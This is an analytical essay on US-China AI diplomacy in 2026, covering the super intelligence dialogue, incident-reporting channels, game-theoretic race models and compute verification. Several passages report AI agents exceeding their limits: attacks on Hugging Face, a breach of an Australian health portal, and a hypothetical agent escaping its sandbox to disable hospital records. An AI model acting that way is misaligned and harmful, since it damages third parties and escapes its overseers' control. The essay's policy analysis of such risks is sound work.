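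AI returned to the agenda through trade negotiations. The weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met for an eighth round of trade talks and, UDN reports, also led a discussion of AI. China's Commerce Ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The ministry evidently wasn't counting the earlier talks in Geneva, perhaps because China's foreign ministry had run them rather than its trade negotiators.

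The change gives AI the attention of two officials with direct access to their presidents. It also ties AI to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Beijing has broken off safety talks over unrelated disputes before. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of US arms sales to Taiwan.

The summit ended on 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese version.

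| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

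Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the word for a system far more capable than any human, and under that definition there would be no incidents to report through the channel yet. The White House presumably means something broader, because it agreed to the channel two months after much weaker agents had attacked Hugging Face. Mint reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the term, said it "respects the US side's wording", which stops short of adopting it. The disagreement is harmless for now, but negotiators who want to define an incident will have to agree on what kind of system can cause one.

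"By November" would have allowed a meeting in October, unlike "in November", but both deadlines had passed by 1 December.

Neither government explained what would count as an incident. It was also unclear what the two sides would tell each other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The two governments disagree more seriously about where the talks should lead. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Beijing says it wants global governance. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo Jiakun, the spokesperson who had warned against fear-mongering two weeks earlier, whether China was moving towards the narrower American approach of safety talks and alerts (Sputnik). Guo didn't answer directly. He repeated that the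 United Nations should be the main channel and said China was also willing to keep in touch with Washington through the "intergovernmental AI dialogue" (Xinhua), the name China had used for the Geneva talks. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes him calling the dialogue "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all".

The US and Chinese governments can discuss AI incidents without settling whether other countries should be included. They could hardly avoid that question if they discussed limits on development, because a limit that bound only the two of them would leave developers elsewhere free to catch up.

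Trump also ruled out a slowdown at the end of the summit. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology to China while the United States was ahead. As far as the public record shows, neither president asked the other to slow down, so China has not had to refuse a limit in negotiations.

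### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

In a speech in New York on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods could do more than an incident channel to reveal dangers in Chinese models, because Chinese evaluators of frontier risks still lag behind American ones.

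Yeni Şafak reports that possible topics included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The second topic overlaps with the ban on AI-assisted bioweapons that Amodei put at the bottom of his ladder of agreements.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had said much the same in Shanghai in July, but this time he proposed it to Trump as joint work. The account includes no remarks by Trump on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes it as a pledge by both sides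 to cooperate more on AI. The White House had not yet published its own account.

American officials made larger claims the next day. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR story, notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. In Shenzhen, Trump had opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A deal between two countries need not be globalist, but a guardrail would presumably control the technology in some way. Trump may only have been paraphrasing Xi's sentence about human control.

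Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that both leaders agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This agreement covers much more than the 2024 nuclear statement. But VOA points out that it was not in any written statement, and the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account mentions no limits on military systems. That report also raises the question of whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Under the second reading, an army could let software choose nearly all the targets.

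In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. The United States could use an incident channel to give Beijing evidence for that claim privately. Because Bessent made the claim on television without details, Beijing can easily dismiss it as an argument for American dominance.

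### Whether the November round took place

The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have been the promised round of the dialogue. Bessent had expected to discuss superintelligence with Chinese officials that week, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). But on 24 November, after the summit had ended, a caption in an opinion article by Gilad Abiri (2026) on the Chinese site Caixin still said the next dialogue was set for that month. UDN gives the date as 27 November and says both sides had confirmed it.

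Neither government seems to have announced that the meeting happened, and its status was still unclear in early December. The two militaries' meetings that month did become public, which makes the silence more noticeable. The militaries discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

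Neither side has published a result from the AI meeting. They may have postponed it after the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips on 16 November and Beijing threatened countermeasures, or they may have met by video without announcing it. The next obvious occasion is the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Sky News Arabia reports that Xi and Trump are due to meet again.

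By early December, the two governments also hadn't finished the military memorandum on preventing accidents that they had promised in September. The Korea Times attributes the delay partly to disagreements within the American administration, so a slow start doesn't prove bad faith.

### What an incident channel needs

Setting up a telephone line is easier than getting a useful warning through it. A company has to warn its own government, that government has to warn the other, and someone there has to be able to act on the warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

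Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make big AI companies report serious incidents at home. At the Hong Kong forum in December, Gong Ke called for mandatory incident reporting, which would meet this requirement in China. China's existing reporting duty covers serious cybersecurity incidents but not dangerous model behavior that doesn't cause one. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. But the channel to Beijing goes through the federal government, so a federal official would still have to learn of the report.

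Gong's comparison with aviation is also useful here. When an airliner crashes, the country where it happened must promptly notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, and their experts may join the investigation. But these rules have not always produced openness. American investigators helped investigate the March 2022 crash of a China Eastern airliner, which killed all 132 people on board, but three years later China had not published a final report.

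The two governments would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has much less reason to report an attack, especially if its own hackers were responsible.

The two sides would also need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, told VOA that he expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an unintended AI cyberattack that puts a hospital out of action. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings, but officials might overlook an important one among dozens of trivial alerts. Chan's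 would produce few alerts, each after the damage had begun. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents offers a compromise, since it requires a country to notify others when a release of radiation may cross its borders and affect their safety. A similar rule for AI would cover an agent that had escaped onto the internet but had not yet harmed anyone.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that Chinese negotiators had run short of time in September and planned to discuss specifics in November. It said the two sides should define "major risk" and serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government failed to report. The post appears in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A penalty for failing to report would go well beyond anything in the September texts, but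 the account proposed no particular penalty and does not speak for the government.

Finally, the channel has to protect secrets, and Triolo thinks its durability depends on this. An American victim would not want to show China which weakness in its network let the agent in. The Chinese side would not want to hand over logs that revealed how capable its model was or how the company had trained it. The two sides could share only what is needed to stop the agent, such as the addresses it is using and the software it has installed, and leave the investigation for later.

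### A Chinese agent in an American hospital

Suppose a Chinese company is training an agent to find security flaws. Without being told to, the agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into the network of an American hospital group and disables the patient records. This incident would meet both Triolo's threshold and Chan's. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face.

The company may not notice that its agent is misbehaving. Alibaba's researchers learned from a firewall alert that theirs was, and a more capable agent might not trigger one. If the agent runs on a copy of an open-weight model that somebody else downloaded, the developer has no logs and so nothing to report. The duty to report would then have to fall on whoever was running the agent, who might be a customer renting a server in a third country.

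If the company does notice the fault, it might repair it and keep quiet, since admitting it could bring lawsuits in America and an inspection in China. Or it might tell city officials, who have spent years promoting the company and would prefer to send Beijing a milder version. News of SARS stalled in Guangdong in roughly this way.

Officials in Beijing could also hold back the report. They would have to decide whether to share news of the accident through the channel or treat it as a state secret. Those responsible for AI safety might want to warn Washington, while the security services might first want to know what the agent had taken. An early admission would give American politicians a new argument for export controls. Waiting a week for a full investigation would look prudent in Beijing, but the hospitals would need the warning within hours.

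Even a prompt warning could fail in Washington, where someone would have to answer, understand the technical details and reach the hospital. Officials sometimes refuse calls even when a line exists, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart rang after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The Americans would also have to believe the attack was an accident, which they could not easily check without the logs that Beijing wanted to keep.

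However, Beijing would have a strong reason to call. American investigators would probably trace the attack to Chinese servers anyway and might conclude that the Chinese state had attacked a hospital. Sisson says communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, where such a mistake could be disastrous. Washington could also call first to tell Beijing what it had seen and ask for help stopping the agent.

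A US–China channel would not oblige anyone to warn a hospital in Australia. This gap already matters, since an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, according to VOA.

Governments have much less incentive to report an incident that has not crossed a border. The agents that misbehaved at Alibaba and DeepSeek did so on the companies' own systems, and neither case would clearly have met Triolo's threshold or Chan's. So a channel could work as intended and Washington could still learn nothing from it about the best evidence so far of dangerous behaviour in Chinese models. To cover such cases, governments would also have to share near misses, as aviation authorities do, although these are the easiest incidents to hide.

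### How much more the relationship can bear

Since 2024, Beijing has accepted talks about AI risks with two very different American administrations. It has agreed in writing to keep nuclear decisions under human control and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xi has also asked for closer coordination on safety. China can do all of this while developing AI as fast as possible. The incident channel may even make Beijing more comfortable with fast development, because a government that expects to hear about accidents has one less reason to slow down.

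Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation on AI. Events in the weeks after the summit mostly support him. Washington tightened the chip rules three days before the presidents met, and the planned AI dialogue produced nothing public. According to an analyst in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump had also become less able to deliver on his promises because the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress.

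McGuire also thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. Sisson says that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit". On this view, the dialogue should not be judged by whether it limits anything yet. Two governments that have never exchanged an honest account of a small accident are unlikely to trust what the other says about a training run. In a loose Cold War precedent, Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 and signed the first SALT agreement in 1972. But the Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles by then, so the hotline may have had little to do with the agreement.

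The AI talks give this hope only slight support so far. Any trust the delegations built in Geneva did not lead to a second round, and two years later China's Commerce Ministry was again referring to a first round. Talks build trust only if each side learns something from the other that it can check. Abiri proposes that the next round discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would help because outsiders could compare published rules with what companies release. A Chinese warning about a small accident that Washington had not already detected would help more. Because giving the warning would embarrass Beijing somewhat, American officials would have reason to believe the next one.

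## Models of a two-country race and the effect of new evidence

Neither Xi Jinping nor Donald Trump has publicly asked the other to slow AI development, so nobody knows how either would respond to a serious offer. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out when a self-interested government should accept such an offer. It shows how evidence of danger could make Beijing more willing to slow down but still not be enough to make it do so, though it can't predict what Chinese leaders will do.

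### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody can measure these quantities. Suppose that China and the United States must each choose whether to pace their AI development or race. If both pace, neither gains on the other and both score 0. If only one races, it gains 6 and the other loses 6, and both face a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them C. If both race, neither gains on the other, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 15%. China's expected scores are:

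| | The United States paces | The United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China paces | 0 | −6 − 0.10C |
| China races | 6 − 0.10C | −0.15C |

China does better by racing as long as C is below 60 if the United States paces, or below 120 if the United States races. The same thresholds apply to the United States, depending on whether China paces or races.

If the loss from the catastrophe is below 60, each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. From 60 to 120, each should pace only if the other does. Above 120, each should pace even if the other races. Since the loss from falling behind is 6, a government would have to think the catastrophe ten times as bad as falling behind before it would keep to a mutual slowdown, and twenty times as bad before it would slow down alone.

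Suppose that both governments start with C at 40, so both race. Chinese testers then find something alarming in a Chinese model, and Beijing raises its estimate of C to 80. Washington doesn't see the evidence or doesn't believe it, and stays at 40. Beijing would now accept a mutual slowdown, because racing against a pacing America would score −2 instead of 0. But America is still racing, so China scores −12 by racing and −14 by pacing, and it continues to race. The evidence has made Beijing willing to accept an offer it would have refused before, but nobody has made the offer, so an outside observer would see no change.

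If Washington's estimate also rose to 80, it would be stable for both governments to pace or for both to race, and each government's choice would depend on what it expected the other to do. In this example, a government should pace if it thinks the chance that the other will pace is at least 120/C − 1. This threshold is 71% when C is 70, 50% when C is 80 and 20% when C is 100. With stronger evidence, the governments therefore need less trust in each other for an agreement to work.

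In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is already this kind of "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They may be right about the danger, but governments act on their own estimates of it. A government that puts C at 40 will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma even if the true figure is 80.

Dario Amodei described much the same problem in an interview with ChinaTalk in 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model. If the two countries were level, he said, both would have reason to keep building "absent very strong evidence of danger". He told people who wanted a pause that their "number one task" should be to develop that evidence, by which he meant a convincing demonstration that AI was an imminent threat to civilisation and to every country. A test result that alarmed only Beijing would not meet his standard,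 however good the test was. The behaviour of his company, Anthropic, has since fitted his account fairly well. It became much more worried in 2026 and offered to slow down with others, but with its rivals still racing it has delayed one training run by at least six weeks.

So far the evidence has raised C, the harm from a catastrophe, as if China had learned something about AI in general. A test of a Chinese model might instead show that Chinese development is unusually dangerous. If C stays at 40 for both countries, and the chance of catastrophe is still 10% when only America races but 30% when both do, China would score −12 by racing and −10 by pacing. It should then pace even though America races.

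This is the strongest case that evidence from Chinese models could slow China down without an American concession. But it requires the danger to come mainly from China's own work. If American models had the same fault, and the chance of catastrophe were 25% with only America racing, China would go back to racing because stopping would barely make it safer. Beijing might also bring the risk back down with a less drastic measure than pacing, such as stricter testing.

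### Four parameters and four outcomes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model of a race to superintelligence to argue that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest. The paper comes from researchers at KU Leuven, in Belgium, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause and campaigns for such a moratorium. It is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed, but anyone can check the mathematics.

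The model has four parameters:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and money.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both countries. A safe win is worth 1, and C can be much larger than that.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas, it determines how far luck can overcome a lead.

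Each country either races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% after looking at several surveys. They put the median forecast for human extinction at around 5%, and cite an older survey in which the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express, mistakenly calls the 15% a survey median.

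The two choices lead to four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", both countries pause because they fear catastrophe more than losing. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", both would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it.

The follower should pause alongside a pausing leader if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

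where P is the leader's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, and e is about 2.718. If the leader races, the follower should pause only if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × P − 1

which is a much higher threshold. The leader's thresholds are the same with 1 − P in place of P. Setting W to 1 and σ to 0.1, as Roussel and colleagues do in one of their cases, gives these ranges for C:

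| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Both would pause but fear betrayal | Leader pauses, follower sprints | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 70% | Below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | Never | Above 4.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

In the last row, the follower races because it has little to lose. Its chance of winning is 10% if both countries pause, but about 33% if it races while the leader pauses.

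Sinha thinks Amodei's plan describes this last situation, since it would have democracies slow down while export controls keep China from overtaking them. He attributes to the model the finding that the follower stops sprinting when its perceived cost of catastrophe rises, not when its chip supply falls. Roussel and colleagues don't quite find this, because they give both countries the same C and leave differing beliefs to future work. But Sinha's conclusion does follow if the two countries' costs can differ. When the leader's chance is 90% and C is 2 for both countries, the leader pauses and the follower sprints. If only the follower's C then rises to 4, both pause.

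He is also right about chips, at least within the model. Tighter controls would widen the gap, and a joint pause would then leave the follower further behind, so the follower would join only if it were more afraid. Its threshold for joining rises from 2.6 to 3.7 as the leader's chance of winning rises from 70% to 90%. But the model assumes that the follower can always sprint, and very severe controls might make that impossible.

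Sinha's conclusion that a change in the follower's beliefs ends the sprint depends on the leader having already paused. The United States has not paused, so the present situation is closer to the worked example, in which China becomes more worried and keeps racing.

### Is a close race more dangerous?

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the lawyer Peter Salib argue that a close race makes cooperation more attractive. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners who are both at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib add that if each increase in a country's lead is worth more than the one before, a country gains least from extra effort when the two are level.

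Amodei took nearly the opposite view in his 2025 interview. He feared that nothing would stop two evenly matched countries, and wanted the United States to have a lead of perhaps two years so that it could spend six months of it on safety. The lead is now roughly half a year, so six months of safety work would use up almost all of it. Roussel and colleagues also say that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the countries are level.

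The table suggests that Goldstein and Salib are right about whether an agreement would hold, and Amodei about what happens without one. When the countries are level, a joint pause is stable from a C of 1.6, lower than in either of the other rows, but a joint race is also stable up to 8.9. Level rivals would want a deal on much weaker evidence of danger than either would need to stop alone. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas at these settings, the range in which both countries can only race is widest when the leader's chance of winning is about 79%. This contradicts their statement that racing is most likely at parity.

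The other two parameters also matter. If W fell from 1 to 0.7, the follower's threshold in the last row would drop from 3.7 to 2.3. Statements such as Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins" push the threshold up, because they signal to Beijing that the loser will get nothing. Lorenzo Falcucci, the policy adviser who objected to Amodei's language about China, suggests talking about shared vulnerability instead, because he thinks countries may agree more easily on what they all could lose than on what each could gain.

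Uncertainty (σ) makes racing less attractive. When the countries are level, doubling σ to 0.2 halves the threshold for a joint pause, from 1.6 to 0.8. Evidence of danger can therefore weaken the case for a pause if it also reduces uncertainty. A Chinese model that improved its own successor without help would frighten officials in Beijing, but it would also show them that the prize was real. The finding would raise C and reduce σ, and the race model does not determine which effect would be larger.

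### What the models assume

When both countries "pause" in the Leuven model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely, and the leader is still more likely to win. This is closer to pacing development with perfect safety than to halting it. The follower is therefore agreeing to a probable defeat, so a pause that actually froze development might appeal to China more than it does in the model.

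Both models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party facing an election may not choose what serves the country's long-term interest. China has no such elections, but it has local governments that subsidise AI companies, ministries with different responsibilities, and companies that want to catch up. Evidence might raise C for the Cyberspace Administration but hardly change it for an official whose career depends on growth.

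In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the AI race, companies and governments make separate decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players usually portray China as taking safety at least as seriously as the United States, and companies as less responsible than either government. The organisers also became much more worried after running the game that fear of losing the race could start a war, which neither model includes. How players behave is weak evidence about Chinese leaders, but a country's choice could easily differ from that of its companies.

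The models also assume that each government knows what the other stands to gain and lose. In practice, Washington cannot see Beijing's C. If Chinese officials said that a secret test had frightened them, American officials might suspect a trick to get chip controls lifted. If Chinese officials said nothing about the test, Washington would have no reason to revise its own estimate, and both countries would go on racing. An action that required a sacrifice, such as keeping a successful model off the market, would be more convincing than a statement, because a government would be unlikely to give up money and influence just to mislead a rival.

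Sharing too much information could also do harm. Roussel and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which knowing more about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely, because competitors skimp on safety. A useful warning would therefore describe a model's fault without revealing how capable the model was, which is difficult when the fault is a dangerous capability.

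Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control of AI is growing, so a moratorium may be closer than most people assume. Their evidence is mainly American and European: open letters, polls of Americans, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and the safety institutes that followed Britain's summit the same year. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Chinese statements of 2026 are better evidence for their claim than anything they cite, but they don't show how Chinese leaders weigh a catastrophe against finishing second in the race.

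### If American companies slowed down first

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They use the estimate to argue that a halt has to cover everyone.

ChinaTalk's analyst thinks China would find it harder to catch up because so much of its progress comes from following closely. He compares Chinese companies to cyclists who ride in another rider's slipstream. Besides distillation, they benefit from learning which methods already work and from buying training data and practice environments that have become cheaper. He estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap.

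That estimate is for a China that could learn nothing from American progress. It isn't a forecast of the effect of an American slowdown, which would depend on the form the slowdown took.

If the US government limited companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate research, the frontier would advance more slowly. ChinaTalk's analyst expects that the United States would then lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. As an illustration, suppose American progress halves for a year and China starts seven months behind. If China kept its full speed, it would finish one month behind. If half of China's speed came from following American work, and that part also slowed by half, it would finish four months behind.

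If companies instead withheld finished models for six more months, China would lose about six months of recent models to learn from. ChinaTalk's analyst expects the true gap to stay the same or grow. But such a delay isn't pacing, and someone in Beijing could reasonably see it as a way to hide American progress.

He rejects the objection that Chinese companies make up for their lack of chips by being cleverer. He argues that useful tricks spread in both directions and that American companies can run more experiments to find them.

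The larger uncertainty is how much Chinese companies will be able to copy in future. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide the code it writes or most of the actions it takes on a customer's computer. If the defences work, China should fall further behind now, but it would depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would slow it less.

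If ChinaTalk's analyst is right, the worked example overstates the danger to the United States of pacing alone. If China gained only 3 and the United States lost only 3 when China raced alone, the United States should pace, whatever China did, once its own C passed 60 instead of 120. China should join it once China's C passed 30. At the starting value of 40, China would already be willing to join, and the United States would be the obstacle. This supports the analyst's conclusion that the United States could regulate its companies without first getting China's agreement.

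### Trade pressure

Salib returned to the subject with Goldstein three weeks after Amodei's September essay. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) assumes that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", could refer to restricting trade or to giving up restrictions in exchange for a slowdown. A bargain would probably involve both, since a threat only works if the other side can avoid the punishment by agreeing.

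In the example, pressure on China could work even if the penalty were fairly small. Suppose C is 80 for the United States, so it would pace if China did, but still 40 for China. China would gain 2 by racing while the United States paced, so any penalty above 2 should outweigh that gain and make China pace.

But Washington would have to be willing to pace too. With both countries at 40, America races, and China would pace only if the penalty were above 4. China would then slow down while America didn't, leaving China in the permanent second place that Salib says Beijing will refuse.

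Pressure would also have no effect on China's choice if Beijing expected the same treatment whatever it did. Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation, so under his plan agreeing to slow down would not free China from them. For Salib's threat to work, Washington would have to name the restrictions it would lift or decline to impose and say what China had to do in return.

The most serious objection to pressure is that it would confirm Beijing's suspicion that Americans want a slowdown to contain China. In the example, that would reduce Beijing's confidence that the United States would keep its side of a deal. When C is 80, China needs at least 50% confidence to pace. A penalty of 1 for racing would lower the requirement to 25%. If China started with 40% confidence, the threat would help as long as that confidence stayed above 25%, but not if it fell to 20%. Nobody knows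 how much a real threat would reduce Beijing's trust, which may already be low.

China can also retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that China controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earths, minerals important to electronics, and has already restricted their export. Intel, Qualcomm and other American chipmakers have earned more in China than at home. When the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods, companies rerouted their supply chains. If Beijing believed that Washington would soon give in to American companies, Washington's threat would be much less effective.

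In 2025, Goldstein and Salib proposed a joint AI laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, in which both governments would share control and tax revenue. If the laboratory had the best models in the world, neither country would fall behind, and each would have less need to watch the other's companies. This would address China's objection to second place better than a threat would. But Washington would have to give up its lead and share technology that it now forbids companies to sell, and neither government has shown any interest in such a laboratory.

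### What verification would require

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that an AI deal requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. In the worked example, self-interest is enough only above 120, where each country should slow down whatever the other does. Between 60 and 120, each government also needs confidence that the other is keeping the agreement, which verification could provide.

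Most proposals start by limiting computing power, because chips are easier to find than ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a country could break the agreement. Inspectors would have to check all the AI chips above it. Scher and colleagues set their limits in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that a chip performs while training a model. They would allow training runs below 10^22 FLOP without oversight, require approval and monitoring from there to 10^24, and ban anything larger. DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed Washington in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have covered it. Pacing could use much higher limits, but the inspectors' task would be similar.

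They would first need to find the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, electricity use, satellite and other intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies can make them. The proposal would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

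Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. In the full draft of the agreement (2025), countries accept continuous checks inside their data centres, by people on site and by instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. The draft compares this to American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without a government inspector present. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that inspectors could re-run part of a company's declared work to see whether they get the same result. If 5% of the declared jobs were false and inspectors re-ran 60 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false job.

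Re-running jobs can show that a declaration is true but not that it is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear declarations for both accuracy and completeness. A country could evade even the most careful inspection of its declared data centres by using an undeclared one. Developers are also getting better at training a model across many sites, each of which might look too small to matter.

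Better algorithms cause another problem, since the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, which is much harder to monitor than a data center. Recursive self-improvement makes monitoring harder still, because an AI that is designing experiments for its successor is running, not training, and inspectors might miss this work even if they could perfectly distinguish the two.

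Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to pace AI development, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. The evaluators could see what a company's AI was working on, which can't be learned from a power meter. But Sinha objects that a bank examiner works for the regulator, whereas the company would invite and contract these evaluators. China would be unlikely to accept the findings of evaluators chosen by Anthropic as proof of American compliance, and Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese institute. Each side would probably want its own people in the other's laboratories.

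This may be the hardest demand. *How to Catch a GPU* considers only technical feasibility and leaves out objections about sovereignty, law and business. Beijing would have to let American inspectors into data centres that may also do military work, and American companies would have to let Chinese inspectors near models whose secrets they accuse Chinese rivals of stealing. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would work technically if governments adopted it today, but admit that the political will doesn't exist and that the plan would give up America's lead. Giving up that lead might help to persuade Beijing, but would make the plan very hard to sell in Washington.

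A narrower agreement would be easier to sign but not always easier to check. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and countries have violated it. A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, the lowest step on Amodei's ladder, could have the same weakness. Sinha cites a more encouraging precedent, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. An AI agreement on the same principle would first cover very large training runs at known sites, and would cover the speed of self-improvement only once somebody could measure it.
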